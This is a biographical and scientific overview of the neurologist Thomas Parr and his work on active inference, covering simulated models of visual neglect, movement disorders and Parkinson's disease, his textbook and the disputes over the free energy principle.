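# Thomas Parr: career and main works

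## Training, posts and the theory he works on

Thomas Parr is a British physician and theoretical neurobiologist at the University of Oxford. He works on active inference, the theory that an agent perceives and acts to keep its sensations in line with the predictions of its internal model, and he applies it to neurological disease. Most readers first encounter his work in the textbook *Active Inference* (Parr, Pezzulo and Friston, 2022), the first comprehensive treatment of the theory. He practises medicine, which is unusual for a theorist of the brain, and in many of his papers he starts from a symptom and works out what fault in the brain's model of the world could produce it. Citation aggregators mix his record with that of a namesake who publishes on antibiotics, so their totals for him are unreliable.

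### Medicine and research in London

Parr took his medical degree and his PhD at University College London (UCL). He worked there with the neuroscientist Karl Friston at the Queen Square Institute of Neurology, according to *Thomas Parr*, an undated author profile in UX Magazine. The profile doesn't include years for either degree, but Parr had joined Friston's centre, the Wellcome Trust Centre for Neuroimaging, by September 2017. Both men gave the centre, which is part of the institute, as their address in *The active construction of the visual world* (Parr and Friston, 2017), a review of how eye movements build up what a person sees. Parr spent much of his doctorate modelling how action contributes to visual perception, according to OUCAGS (2025), Oxford's graduate school for clinical academics.

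Friston developed active inference and the free energy principle, the wider claim behind it. When the textbook came out, he was a professor at the institute and scientific director of the imaging centre, by then renamed the Wellcome Centre for Human Neuroimaging. His group is unusual in developing both theories of the brain and statistical tools for brain scans, using much of the same mathematics for both. The centre distributes SPM, a free software package that laboratories use to analyse brain images and that also contains standard routines for simulating active inference. *On the Minimal Theory of Consciousness Implicit in Active Inference* (2024), which Parr co-authored, used those routines for its simulations. Researchers elsewhere can therefore start from public code if they want to rerun or alter a model of this kind.

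In 2020 the group, including Parr, applied one of its imaging methods, dynamic causal modelling, to the COVID-19 epidemic. The method fits a model of hidden causes to measured data. In the reports whose abstracts the Australian Research Data Commons (ARDC) has collected, the group used counts of cases, deaths and tests instead of brain signals. In June it wrote that infections were highly unlikely to rebound if social distancing was eased gradually, and that any second wave would be due almost entirely to the loss of immunity. In September, as a second wave was starting in Britain, it estimated that effective immunity in the population lasted about three months.

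Parr stayed at the centre after his doctorate. He gave it as his address in May 2020, in his single-author paper *Inferring What to Do (And What Not to)*, and again in March 2021, in *The computational neurology of movement under active inference*, a paper with Limanowski and colleagues that simulates a clinical examination of the motor system. The author note to Parr, Pezzulo and Friston's *Active Inference* describes him as a postdoctoral scholar at the centre and a practising clinician, though it does not name a hospital. He was therefore already dividing his time between research and patients before he left London.

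### The move to Oxford and the clinical fellowship

He was still listed at UCL when he spoke to the Oxford Neurotheory Forum on 25 November 2022, according to the notice for the talk, *Computational Neurology and Active Inference* (2022). In December 2023, *Active Inference and Intentional Behaviour* (Friston, Salvatori and colleagues, 2023) listed him at Oxford's Nuffield Department of Clinical Neurosciences. He probably moved in the thirteen months between, though listed affiliations can be out of date. His grant number also suggests this timing. In the acknowledgements of *On the Minimal Theory of Consciousness Implicit in Active Inference*, he thanks the National Institute for Health and Care Research (NIHR), the main public funder of health research in England, for an Academic Clinical Fellowship with the reference ACF-2023-13-013, where "2023" appears to be the year of the award.

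An Academic Clinical Fellow is a doctor in a British specialty training post with part of the time reserved for research. Ordinarily, a new graduate in Britain who wants to be a hospital doctor spends two foundation years rotating through departments, then trains in one specialty for several years before applying for posts as a consultant, the senior grade. This path reserves no time for research, so a trainee who wants to do it has to step out of the programme or work in the evenings. In The Queen's College, Oxford's profile *Dr Richard W Mifsud*, a fellow in emergency medicine describes combining research and clinical work while training to become a consultant. Many fellows use the reserved time to prepare for a doctorate, but Mifsud had his before he went to medical school. Parr also held a PhD before he took up the fellowship, so he could spend the time on an established line of work.

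Parr's research and clinical training both deal with neurological disease. OUCAGS describes his research as an attempt to understand its symptoms and signs, especially the cognitive disorders that come with neurodegeneration, which neurology trainees see in clinic.

Parr's current post is a little less certain. His last documented title is NIHR Academic Clinical Fellow in Neurology. Metacast's *S4E16 How do human brains inform "thinking" machines, with Dr. Thomas Parr* (2024), a podcast notice from December of that year, gives him this title and describes him as a practising clinician. OUCAGS gave him the same title in June 2025, and so did IAI's *Thomas Parr*, his author page at the Institute of Art and Ideas, a British publisher of debates and essays, in July 2026. However, an outside website may keep a title long after it has lapsed, and the fellowship is a fixed-term training post, so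 an award made in 2023 could well be at or near its end. The most recent evidence, a review he and Friston published on 25 September 2026, shows that he was still attached to the Nuffield Department but gives no rank. There is no sign so far of a lectureship or a consultant post.

### Active inference in words

*Your brain does not perceive reality, it predicts it*, which Parr wrote for a general audience, starts with what the reader is doing at that moment. Each eye movement along the line selects the data that will best settle what comes next. If there is a sound in the background, the reader turns towards it and so gets the information needed to identify it. The example of the sound, slightly extended, is enough to introduce all of the theory's vocabulary.

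Suppose someone at home hears a thud from the kitchen. The cat might have jumped off the counter, a housemate might have put down a bag, or a shelf might have come away from the wall. To infer the cause, the listener needs some idea of the sound each would make, such as a soft thump from the cat or a crash with breaking crockery from the shelf. A generative model is a probabilistic account of how hidden causes like these produce sensory data. Perception uses the model in reverse, to infer the causes from the data.

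Friston and Parr (2026) explain in *The phantastic organ* that a generative model has two parts, a likelihood and a prior. The likelihood is the probability of the data given each cause, and the prior is the probability the model assigns to each cause before new data arrive. The cat jumps down every night and shelves hardly ever fall, so a listener with ordinary priors will think of the cat first, even if the thud was rather loud. Friston and Parr illustrate the power of priors with a painting by Giuseppe Arcimboldo from about 1590, which shows a bowl of vegetables one way up and a human face the other. The vegetables are the same in both positions, but the viewer's priors make them look like a face in one.

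How far the sound should shift the listener's opinion depends on precision, the confidence given to a signal or belief. With the radio on, the thud is muffled and has low precision, so the listener's opinion stays close to the prior. In a silent house, the same sound has higher precision and can overturn the prior. Friston and Parr compare this to a statistician judging the size of an effect against its standard error. They propose that the brain represents precision as gain, with chemical messengers turning up or down the response of neurons that carry prediction errors, the mismatches between what the model predicted and what arrived. They link noradrenaline with the precision of priors, acetylcholine with that of sensory signals and dopamine with the selection of actions, and they present these links as hypotheses with growing support. Precision is the theory's most important idea for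 medicine, because a person whose brain sets it wrongly can draw false conclusions even with healthy senses, and many disorders involve those same messengers.

The theory starts from surprise, which here means how improbable the data are under the model, whatever caused them. To calculate it exactly, the brain would have to consider every possible cause of every sensation, and in a realistic world there are far too many. Variational free energy is a computable upper bound on surprise, and it measures how poorly a model and its current beliefs account for the data. If the listener thinks "cat" and then hears plates smash, free energy is high; changing the belief to "shelf" lowers it. An agent that keeps adjusting its beliefs to lower free energy will end up near the best explanation its model can offer, without calculating surprise exactly. The name comes from physics. Friston and Parr trace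 the mathematics to a method that Richard Feynman published in 1955, and they note that Peter Dayan and Geoffrey Hinton used it for an early learning system, the Helmholtz machine.

So far this is an account of perception, which requires only a passive listener. The "active" part of the name comes from a second way to remove a mismatch, which is to change the data. The listener can do this by getting up to look. According to the theory, the brain turns the head by predicting the sensations that a turned head would produce, and reflexes in the brainstem and spinal cord move the muscles until the prediction comes true. This differs from the usual view that the brain sends commands to the muscles.

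The listener still has to choose whether to stay in the chair, glance through the doorway or walk to the kitchen. Active inference ranks such options by expected free energy, a score that is lower the more information and the more preferred outcomes a course of action is expected to bring. A glance takes almost no effort and may settle the question, while walking to the kitchen would settle it for certain but interrupt the reading. In his popular article, Parr argues that curiosity is as basic to behaviour as reward. He and Friston apply the same idea to saccades, the rapid eye movements from one point to another that people make two or three times a second. They treat each one as an experiment that tests a guess about what the person would see by looking there.

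Readers from other fields are often confused about where the preferences come from. In many theories of decision, an agent has beliefs about the world and a separate scale of values. Active inference writes the values into the priors, so the agent expects to be warm, fed and undisturbed, and acts to make that expectation true. This neatly represents beliefs and values with one kind of quantity, but it takes the word "belief" far from its ordinary meaning. A person who shivers and reaches for a jumper need not consciously believe that they are warm. Friston and colleagues acknowledge this difference and say that such terms have a precise but narrow mathematical meaning in their models.

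Parr uses an effect called Troxler fading to illustrate the link between seeing and acting. When people stare at a cross in the middle of a coloured picture and keep their eyes still, the colours at the edge fade, then return as soon as the eyes move. In a 2019 article, whose abstract is in the ARDC record, he and his co-authors explained the fading as a build-up of uncertainty about what is out there when the brain gets no fresh samples. Physiologists have long explained it by the way visual neurons adapt to an unchanging stimulus. Both accounts predict that the fading will stop when the eyes move, so the demonstration by itself does little to decide between them.

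The larger dispute concerns the free energy principle, Friston's claim that systems which persist can be described as minimising free energy. The principle is broader than active inference, although Parr calls the two almost synonymous. Active inference is about agents that perceive and act, while the principle covers anything that stays intact and distinct from its surroundings. Friston and colleagues apply it to nerve cells growing in a dish. Critics object that nothing could refute such a general claim, a charge that Parr reports in his article. They have a point about the principle on its own, because if every system that lasts fits the description, observing another one tells us nothing new. A model of a particular task is easier to refute, because the modeller has to specify a generative model, with its priors and precisions, and the result makes predictions about eye movements or brain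 connections that can turn out wrong. Parr has tested some of his own models with eye tracking and functional imaging, as OUCAGS notes. Even then, a modeller with enough choice over the priors can reproduce almost any behaviour after the event. How much a model explains therefore depends on whether the modeller fixed those choices beforehand or had independent evidence for them from anatomy or patients.

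## Models of neurological disorders, from visual neglect to Parkinson's disease

Visual neglect is a disorder, usually after a stroke, in which a patient fails to attend to one side of space, most often the left. Doctors can test for it by asking the patient to cross out every line on a sheet of scattered lines. A patient with neglect tends to miss those on the left. Eye tracking shows the same bias, with far more saccades to the right than to the left. Strokes in the cortex or in nuclei deep beneath it can cause the disorder, so a theory of neglect has to explain why such different injuries produce such similar symptoms.

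### Three simulated lesions that look alike

Parr and Friston (2017), in *The Computational Anatomy of Visual Neglect*, adapted the crossing-out test for a simulated viewer that moves only its eyes. Black targets lie on an eight-by-eight grid, and each turns red once the viewer has looked at it. The viewer can jump to any of the 64 squares at any moment. Its priors make black targets preferred and red ones unexpected, and it starts with a weak but accurate idea of where the targets are. The study involved no patients or volunteers.

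The viewer's next move depends on a short formula:

ln P(π) = ln E(π) − γG(π)

P(π) is the prior probability of a course of action π, here a saccade to one particular square, before the probabilities are rescaled to sum to one. G is expected free energy, which in this task is low for squares where the viewer expects a preferred sight or new information. E is habit, a bias towards some saccades that doesn't depend on the viewer's current beliefs. The precision γ sets the weight of G relative to E.

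In the first of three simulated lesions, the viewer is too sure of its beliefs about the left half of the grid. The model stores what the viewer has learned about each square as a set of counts. If the counts for "target" and "no target" are one each, the probability of a target is a half, and a single sighting raises it to two thirds. If the counts are a hundred each, the same sighting raises it only from 0.5 to about 0.502. Parr and Friston started the left half of the grid with very large counts. The viewer could then learn almost nothing by looking left, so its eyes went right, where it could learn more. On this account, a patient neglects the left because the brain treats it as already known.

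The second lesion changes the habit term E, making rightward saccades more probable from the start. The third changes the prior over eye-position signals, so the viewer expects its eyes to be pointing right and makes this true by looking there.

They matched each lesion to a structure damaged by strokes in patients with neglect. The counts correspond to a branch of the superior longitudinal fasciculus, a white matter tract. It links the temporoparietal junction, which helps detect targets, with the frontal eye fields, which help direct gaze. They placed the habit in the putamen, part of the basal ganglia, and the expectation about eye position in the pulvinar, a nucleus of the thalamus. They drew these matches from published anatomy and did not test them in the study.

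Over 20 saccades, the healthy viewer searched both sides of the grid, while the three damaged viewers kept mostly to the right, much as patients do, and had nearly identical scan paths. This offers a reason why one syndrome can have several causes. It also exposes the method's main weakness. Because different faults can produce nearly the same search pattern, reproducing that pattern cannot show which of the three faults a patient has, or whether the patient has any of them.

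Parr and Friston addressed part of this problem by generating 40 saccades from each version of the model and calculating how probable each sequence was under every version. The comparison separated the healthy viewer from the damaged ones and correctly identified the tract lesion, although its scan path looked like the others. It could not distinguish the habit lesion from the eye-position lesion, and they suggested adding reaction times, pupil size or electrical recordings. The exercise was easier than a real diagnosis because the true model was always among the candidates and its parameter values were known exactly.

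Some patients look over the whole page but miss the left side of each object on it. Many accounts attribute this to a second frame of reference, centred on the object. The 2017 model produces a similar effect from the same fault at a finer scale. Its simulated viewer represents space as quadrants within quadrants. Excessive certainty at the coarsest level biases the viewer's gaze to the right of the whole page, and the same excess at finer levels biases it to the right of each small region. However, the simulation keeps the head still and does not account for evidence that the arrangement of objects can tilt the frame of reference.

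The paper also contains two predictions for healthy people. Magnetic stimulation that disrupts communication between the frontal and right temporoparietal regions should produce eye movements that fit the tract lesion better than the other two lesions. The connection between those regions should also strengthen as a person learns where the targets are.

### A measurement in healthy volunteers

In *Dynamic Causal Modelling of Active Vision* (2019), Parr, Mirza and colleagues tested the second prediction. They tracked the eye movements of 14 healthy, right-handed volunteers aged 18 to 35 and measured their brains' magnetic fields with magnetoencephalography. In each trial, sixteen black dots appeared on a screen for 15 seconds, and each turned red when the volunteer looked at it. Volunteers were told to look at the black dots and avoid the red ones, and they looked at about three dots a second.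 The team compared the first eight dots of each trial with the last eight, using more than 6,500 recorded events for each half.

They used dynamic causal modelling, which the group later applied to COVID-19, to find out which connections had changed. They considered four connections, two running from the right temporoparietal junction up to the left and right frontal eye fields and two running back down. Each could change between the early and late dots or stay the same, which gives 16 possible models, including one in which nothing changes. The method scores each model by how well it accounts for the data, with a penalty for complexity.

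In the most probable of the 16 models, both descending connections changed, as did the ascending connection to the right frontal eye field. This model had a probability of 0.827, assuming that one of the 16 was correct. The descending connections, which are inhibitory overall, weakened as the search went on, while the ascending connection strengthened slightly. The temporoparietal region could therefore influence the frontal eye fields more strongly late in the trial. A second analysis, which treated each of the 16 dots as a separate event, showed that the change built up gradually.

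The theory could have failed this test, since the model without any change might have won. But the prediction was rather loose. In 2017 Parr and Friston had expected a stronger connection. By 2019 the team allowed for either stronger ascending signals or weaker descending inhibition, and they mostly found weaker inhibition. The winning model's probability of 0.827 is also based on a comparison with only 15 variants of the same network. Late fixations differ from early ones in other ways, including that fewer black dots remain, so learning may not be the whole explanation. Because the team pooled all 14 volunteers' recordings before fitting the models, the result doesn't show how much the effect varied from person to person.

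The evidence on neglect itself is indirect. If this pathway carries what a person learns from each glance, someone whose stroke cuts it would learn little from glances to the left, as in the first simulated lesion. Parr and colleagues proposed testing this by disrupting the connection with magnetic stimulation. They noted that earlier experiments had already altered visual search by stimulating the right temporoparietal junction. Those experiments support the choice of region but do not establish what it computes.

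### Movement and the neurological examination

In a 2021 paper in *Brain*, Parr, Jakub Limanowski, Vishal Rawji and Friston simulated versions of two tests used in neurological examinations. In one, the doctor taps a tendon to test the reflex. In the other, the patient touches their own nose and then the doctor's moving finger. The researchers wanted to know whether faults in a single generative model would group into the syndromes that neurologists already recognise.

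In Parr and his colleagues' account, the motor cortex sends the spinal cord a prediction of each muscle's length and how fast it is changing. Sensory fibres signal the actual values, and motor neurons contract the muscle until the two agree. A tap on the tendon briefly adds a false, unpredicted signal of stretch, and the same reflex corrects the mismatch with a jerk.

The descending signal also sets the precision of the signal from the muscle, which determines how strongly the reflex responds to a mismatch. Above the reflexes, one level of the model plans a short series of points for the hand to pass through. A slower level at the top tracks the current target and links the separate movements. The team changed four parameters.

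| What they changed | What followed in the simulation | Syndrome it resembles |
|---|---|---|
| Precision of sensory signals set too high | Fast, large tendon reflex; reaching still accurate | Damage to the corticospinal tract, which runs from the cortex to the spinal cord |
| Random disturbances treated as smoother over time than they are | Arm swings after the tap; hand overshoots its targets and oscillates | Cerebellar disease |
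| Precision of plans (γ) set too low | Late start; slow, small movements | Parkinson's disease |
| Link between the top and middle levels weakened | Hand goes astray when the target changes, then recovers | Frontal-lobe disorder affecting planning and memory |

The parkinsonian result shows how a fault in choosing movements can look like a fault in the arm. When γ is low, no plan is clearly favoured over the others, so the hand's next target stays near the start or falls in the middle of the alternatives. The hand reaches each of these targets without difficulty.

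These simulations are a harder test than the one for neglect, because each fault has to produce the right signs in two different examinations. The team point out that a proposed cerebellar fault would be a poor hypothesis if it made the reflex swing but left reaching intact; theirs makes the reflex swing and impairs reaching. Excessive sensory precision leaves reaching intact, which fits patients with corticospinal damage, although the team concede that the task is too simple to reveal the trouble such patients have with grasping. The model does not produce the resting tremor of Parkinson's disease. The team suggest that the tremor arises elsewhere in the motor network, and they cite monkeys with damage to the dopamine-producing midbrain, which develop it only if they have further lesions.

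Stiff-person syndrome, a rare disease, provides some independent support for the account of brisk reflexes. Patients have exaggerated reflexes even though the corticospinal tract is intact. They have antibodies against an enzyme that helps to make GABA, an inhibitory messenger, and this enzyme is present near the same spinal synapses that the tract is supposed to restrain. This fits the idea that the tract normally turns down the reflex's gain, but exaggerated reflexes have other possible explanations. In their 2025 review *Priors and proprioceptive predictions*, Parr, Ramstead and Friston note that another school attributes stiffness after a stroke to a lower reflex threshold. A lower threshold makes the muscle respond at a shorter length, whereas a higher gain makes it respond more strongly to the same mismatch. The 2021 simulations varied the gain and did not compare the two explanations.

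A more general objection comes from the complete class theorems, mathematical results that Parr and colleagues cite themselves. Under these theorems, any behaviour is optimal given some set of priors, so finding priors that reproduce a symptom does not show that the brain computes it that way. The team grant that this makes their starting point trivial in one sense, but answer that the theorems also define the task, which is to find the particular priors behind a disorder and then look for them in the brain. On this view, a simulated lesion yields a hypothesis. It can rule out a bad explanation, as with the tremor, and lead to predictions beyond the behaviour that the modeller set out to copy.

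They make several such predictions. If the cerebellum estimates how smoothly things change over time, patients with cerebellar damage should be worse at judging visual motion as well as at moving. An earlier study had already found this, which is weaker support than a result obtained after the prediction. They also expect brain scans to show weaker signals from the basal ganglia in both parkinsonian and frontal patients when they switch between tasks. Finally, they conjecture why people with Parkinson's disease who can hardly start a movement can pedal a moving bicycle. The slow level of the model might supply a context in which pedalling is the obvious thing to do, through a pathway that depends less on dopamine.

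The answer is fair, but the 2021 paper still offers only hypotheses about patients. It contains no patient data. The team compared the simulated hand paths by eye with published traces from people with cerebellar injuries, and did not fit the model to those traces or to anyone's reflexes.

### Lost rhythm in Parkinson's disease

Parr's next study of movement dealt with arrhythmokinesis, a loss of rhythm in repetitive movements such as finger tapping. The psychiatrist Fredric Wertham used the word for patients with cerebellar disease, but many studies have since found it in Parkinson's disease. *Arrhythmokinesis is evident during unimanual not bimanual finger tapping in Parkinson's disease* describes it as a useful marker of severity and of how well drugs or deep brain stimulation are working.

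*Inferring when to move*, by Parr, Oswal and Manohar, was published online in December 2024 and in a journal issue dated February 2025. It models a person making an alternating movement in time with a regular sound. The generative model includes several internal clocks that run at different speeds. The simulated person infers which clock best explains the sound and ties each action to a point in that clock's cycle. In this way, separate, well-timed actions can arise from a continuous process.

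To mimic Parkinson's disease, they disrupted parameters that set the priors for these inferences. The model then reproduced three features of the disease: movements that shrink with repetition, movements that become hurried (festination), and a complete breakdown of the repetition. It also reproduced some of the electrical activity associated with the disease. All of these results come from simulation. OUCAGS summarises the idea as a breakdown in the brain's internal clock, but in the model the fault lies as much in the inferences that select and use a clock as in the clocks themselves.

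The account offers an explanation for why a metronome, or stripes painted on the floor, can help people with Parkinson's disease move more fluently. Parr and colleagues suggest in their review that such cues restore confidence in timing. A strong external beat would give the brain good evidence for one clock even when its priors are poor.

Studies of patients give the clock hypothesis mixed support. *Heightened orofacial, manual, and gait variability in Parkinson’s disease* attributes unsteady rhythm in speech, hand movements and walking to one general impairment, which is what a fault in shared timing would produce. In *Temporal synchronization during bilateral foot-tapping and its relationship with gait disturbance*, patients tapped to a sound less regularly than healthy people and tended to tap ahead of the beat, especially when their feet alternated. In the finger-tapping study, patients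 lost rhythm when they used one hand but not when they used both, which is harder to reconcile with a shared clock. A simple clock fault should affect both tasks, so the model would need another mechanism, perhaps a way for one hand to steady the other.

It is also unclear whether the clock runs slow or fast in Parkinson's disease. Tokushige, Terao and colleagues (2018), in *Does the Clock Tick Slower or Faster in Parkinson's Disease?*, point out that some studies suggest a slow clock, while patients' hurried steps and taps suggest a fast one. A model with many clocks could probably fit either result unless the modeller fixed the direction of the error in advance.

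In *Conscious active inference II*, which argues for a quantum theory of consciousness, Wiest and Puniani (2025) say the model impressively accounts for features of Parkinson's disease, but they note that it times movements to a predictable external stimulus. The simulated task therefore doesn't cover self-paced tapping, in which patients also lose their rhythm.

Other kinds of model can also reproduce parkinsonian signs. The review *Computational Modeling of Parkinson's Disease Across Scales* describes networks of simulated neurons that show fewer self-started movements and the excessive beta rhythms (13 to 30 cycles a second) typical of the disease. These networks model cells and circuits, so they could describe how the brain carries out the inferences in Parr's model. They could equally produce the same signs without any inference about clocks, and matching the symptoms is not enough to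 tell which explanation is right.

### From syndromes to individual patients

Parr has also begun to apply the approach to differences between patients who share a diagnosis. OUCAGS describes an international collaboration, with a 2023 publication, on how people decide whether something is worth the effort. The aim is computational phenotyping, which means describing each patient by the parameter values that best explain their behaviour. The researcher uses the model to infer these values, such as the value of γ, from the patient's choices or movements.

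In their 2021 movement paper, Parr and colleagues suggest that a movement is effortful when a person's priors make it improbable. When γ is low, expected free energy has less influence and those priors dominate, so goal-directed action takes more effort. Of two patients who both seem apathetic, one might have low precision over plans and the other strong priors in favour of staying still, a difference that a questionnaire would miss. The team hope eventually to track a disease through these parameters, choose suitable candidates for trials, and simulate treatments before patients try them.

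This plan depends on whether behaviour contains enough information to recover the parameters. In the neglect study, eye movements could not distinguish a faulty habit from a faulty expectation about eye position, even though every value in the simulation was known. Real patients have unknown values, get tired and often have more than one lesion. Fitted parameters might still be useful in the clinic if they predicted who would respond to a drug, whether or not the brain computes anything like γ. To test this, researchers would have to fit the model to patients before treatment and check whether its parameters predict the outcome better than standard clinical scores.

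## The textbook and the theory papers with his main collaborators

Parr developed and explained the mathematics used in his clinical models with a small group of co-authors. Apart from Friston, the most frequent are Lancelot Da Costa, Noor Sajid and Giovanni Pezzulo. Da Costa, a mathematician, divided his time between Imperial College London and Friston's centre at UCL. Sajid, a computational neuroscientist, worked at the same centre. Pezzulo is a cognitive scientist in Rome, at the Institute of Cognitive Sciences and Technologies of Italy's National Research Council.

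### The theory in discrete steps

By 2020, researchers had extended active inference so often that newcomers struggled to see how its principle related to the models built on it. Da Costa, Parr and colleagues set out one large branch of the theory as a single derivation in *Active inference on discrete state-spaces* (2020). In this branch, time moves in steps and the world is always in one of a finite number of states. Such models suit choices between distinct options, whereas continuous models suit the movement of a limb.

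The agent's generative model is a set of tables. One gives the probability of each observation in each state, another the probability of moving from state to state under each action, and a third the probability of each starting state. Da Costa and colleagues used these tables to derive how an agent should update its beliefs, and proposed how neurons might do the same. The proposal about neurons is a "process theory", a hypothesis that brain recordings could contradict. They distinguished it from active inference as a principle, which follows from assumptions about systems that persist and have a boundary with their surroundings.

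Perception lowers variational free energy, F:

F = Σₛ Q(s) ln [Q(s) / P(o, s)] = D[Q(s) ‖ P(s | o)] − ln P(o)

Here o is an observation, s is a hidden state, and Σₛ is a sum over all the states. Q(s) is the agent's current belief about the state. P(o, s) is the probability of the observation and state together under the generative model, and P(s | o) is the exact probability of the state given the observation. D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. It is zero when they match and never negative. The last term, −ln P(o), is surprise, so F is never lower than surprise and equals it when the agent's belief is exact.

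For planning, the agent scores each policy π, a sequence of actions, by its expected free energy, G. If the agent's inferences are exact, the score for one time step is:

G(π) = −E{D[Q(s | o, π) ‖ Q(s | π)]} − E{ln P(o | C)}

E is an average over the observations that the agent expects if it follows π. Q(s | π) is its belief about the state before it makes the observation, and Q(s | o, π) is its belief afterwards. The first term therefore measures the information the agent expects to gain. In the second term, C stands for the agent's preferences, and P(o | C) is higher for observations it prefers. Both terms are in nats, the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms. Some papers write the preferences as P(o), which can mislead readers because the formula for surprise uses the same symbol.

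Suppose a lamp behind a screen is either red or green, with equal probability, and one glance will show which. There is also a sweet on the table, which the lamp's colour doesn't affect. The glance gains ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, of information but brings nothing the agent prefers, so its G is −0.69. Taking the sweet gives no information but is worth 0.5 on the same scale, meaning the agent's model rates getting the sweet about 1.65 times as probable as getting nothing. Its G is −0.5. The agent chooses the action with the lower G, so it looks first. A second glance would have a G of zero because the agent already knows the colour, so it then takes the sweet.

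The agent chooses probabilistically. In the formula from the neglect study, the precision γ multiplies G. An agent with no habits looks first 55% of the time if γ is 1 and 87% of the time if γ is 10. The preference for looking first also depends on scoring one step at a time. If the sweet stays available, "look, then take" and "take, then look" both total −1.19, so neither order scores better.

### A comparison with reinforcement learning

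An agent that cared only about sweets would have no reason to look at the lamp. Reinforcement learning, the standard approach to such problems in computer science, trains an agent to maximise a numerical reward. Sajid, Ball, Parr and Friston compared it with active inference in *Active Inference: Demystified and Compared* (2021). Philip Ball worked on machine learning in Oxford's Department of Engineering Science.

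They used a small version of FrozenLake, a test game distributed by OpenAI. The agent starts in the corner of a three-by-three grid, with a Frisbee on one of two squares and a hole in the other. An episode ends when the agent reaches either square or has made 15 moves, and reaching the Frisbee scores 100. The Frisbee and the hole stayed in place in one version of the game and swapped places at episodes 21, 121, 141, 251 and 451 in the other.

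Two of the five agents used Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of the value of each action on each square. One chose a random action 10% of the time, while the other began by acting at random and gradually stopped. A third agent used Bayesian reinforcement learning, which holds probabilities for how the world works and where the reward is. The last two used active inference, one with a preference for the Frisbee over the hole and one with no preferences. The team ran each agent 200 times for 500 episodes.

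| Agent | Average score, fixed lake | Average score, changing lake |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, 10% random | 97.8 | 66.1 |
| Q-learning, randomness fading | 80.4 | 65.1 |
| Bayesian reinforcement learning | 99.8 | 64.4 |
| Active inference | 99.9 | 98.9 |
| Active inference, no preferences | 50.0 | 50.2 |

After the first swap, the reinforcement learners did badly for about 40 episodes, while the active inference agent recovered after one. Its generative model already contained both layouts, so it only had to infer that the lake had switched, whereas the reinforcement learners had to unlearn the old layout. The Bayesian reinforcement learner adapted more slowly with each swap because it had accumulated so many counts in favour of its earlier beliefs, much as large counts stopped the simulated neglect patient from learning about the left.

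The large gap in the last column therefore mostly shows the benefit of knowing in advance that there are two layouts. Sajid and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian learner with explicit beliefs about the layout might do as well, and they present the simulations as an illustration of concepts. When they gave the agents equivalent rewards and preferences on the fixed lake, the Bayesian learner and the active inference agent behaved almost identically. With no rewards at all, the Q-learner went round in circles and scored nothing, but the Bayesian learner kept exploring, as the active inference agent did, and the two reached the Frisbee at similar rates, 40% and 44%.

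The most unusual result came from agents that learned their preferences from experience. Some fell into the hole repeatedly and came to prefer it, and after five trials one such agent went straight there. Under active inference, this agent is a success because it behaves consistently with its own model. The team concede that anyone who wanted it to reach the Frisbee would consider it a failure.

Larger problems need neural networks instead of hand-written tables, and the formula's information term encourages exploration less reliably in these networks. In *Deconstructing deep active inference*, an agent that minimised expected free energy failed to explore its environment, and in some circumstances its version of the information term led it to lose information. It was still unclear which form of the term would suit neural networks.

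### The textbook

MIT Press published Parr, Pezzulo and Friston's textbook in March 2022, with a free electronic edition, and released a paperback in August 2025. In a note at the front, Friston says, "I did not write much of this book", and credits his co-authors with its clear style. Five chapters explain the theory and five show how to use it.

The textbook introduces the theory by two routes. The "low road" starts with Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability given new data. It then presents minimising variational free energy as a practical approximation to this rule, first for perception and then for action and planning.

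The "high road" starts with the problem of staying alive. A fish has to stay in water and a person has to keep a stable temperature, so each must avoid sensations that would be surprising for a creature of its kind. Each also needs a boundary. The authors describe this as a Markov blanket, the set of variables through which the inside and the outside affect each other. A cell's membrane is an example. By this argument, every living thing must minimise free energy to persist. The fourth chapter connects the two roads mathematically, and the fifth proposes how neurons might carry out the calculations.

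A researcher who accepts only the low road can still build every kind of model in the second half of the book. Its central chapter gives a four-step recipe, which the frozen lake illustrates. First, the modeller decides what the system is and where its boundary lies. The agent on the lake senses its position and score and can move in four directions. Second, the modeller chooses the form of the generative model, such as discrete or continuous, with one level or several. Third, the modeller fills in the hidden states and priors and decides which of them the agent can learn. The lake has 18 hidden states, nine positions in each of two layouts. Fourth, the modeller specifies the process that produces the observations. This process need not match the agent's model, and Parr's simulated lesions rely on that difference. In the neglect study, the grid was the same for every viewer and only the viewer's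 model of it changed.

In *Generative Models for Active Vision* (2021), Parr, Sajid and colleagues set out what a brain would need to know to predict the image on the retina. Their model starts with the room the person is in and uses it to predict which objects are there. It then scales, rotates and places each object before working out what the eye would see from its current position. As evidence that the brain does something similar, they cite experiments in which people took longer to recognise an object the further it had been turned from its familiar position. They left how neurons would solve the problem for a later paper.

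The remaining chapters cover models in discrete and continuous time, the fitting of models to data, and links with other theories of behaviour. An appendix explains a sample of the computer code. The book leaves out most of the physics, but Parr's website has a graphical introduction to it. MIT Press' *Active Inference Book Post-Publication Corrections* lists errors in early copies, including an instruction in a third-chapter box to maximise expected free energy, which should have been to minimise it.

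In *Book review* (2026), Lars-Gunnar Lundh, a psychologist at Lund University, writes that the book's concepts could help to unify psychology. He finds it harder to accept that preferences are beliefs about what is likely to happen, especially in bacteria, which seem to him too simple to have beliefs. The theory's narrow, mathematical sense of "belief" avoids this problem but leaves out much of the psychological meaning that interested Lundh.

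Lundh defends the theory against the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who in 2024 revived the old objection that organisms wanting to avoid surprise should find a dark room and stay there. Lundh replies that surprise is always relative to an organism's model. People expect light and find a dark room full of uncertainty, so they switch on the lamp. Some cave animals have different models and do stay in the dark. This is a good answer, but it means the theory can predict whether a creature will seek light or darkness only after someone has specified the creature's model.

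### Disputes over the free energy principle

The same difficulty lies behind the charge, which Parr reports in his popular article, that nothing could refute the free energy principle. He and his co-authors had already conceded part of this in *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* (Friston, Da Costa and colleagues, 2022), where they agree that the principle is not falsifiable as a mathematical statement. They compare it to Hamilton's principle of least action, a rule from which physicists derive the paths of moving bodies. Nobody can learn to throw a ball from that rule, but it provides what is needed to simulate a particular throw. They add that the free energy principle may be falsifiable in one respect, because the class of real things it is meant to describe might not meet its assumptions. Da Costa included the text in his doctoral thesis, *Probabilistic Principles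 for Biophysics and Neuroscience* (2024).

The comparison is fair, but it sets a high standard. Physicists accept least action because the same few short formulas have given correct predictions for a huge range of systems. Modellers in active inference usually write a new generative model for each task, so a good fit is weaker evidence for the approach as a whole. For instance, Parr's recordings of visual search tested his account of neglect, not the free energy principle. Friston makes a similar distinction in the textbook's preface, where he says that accepting natural selection does not help him understand why he speaks French.

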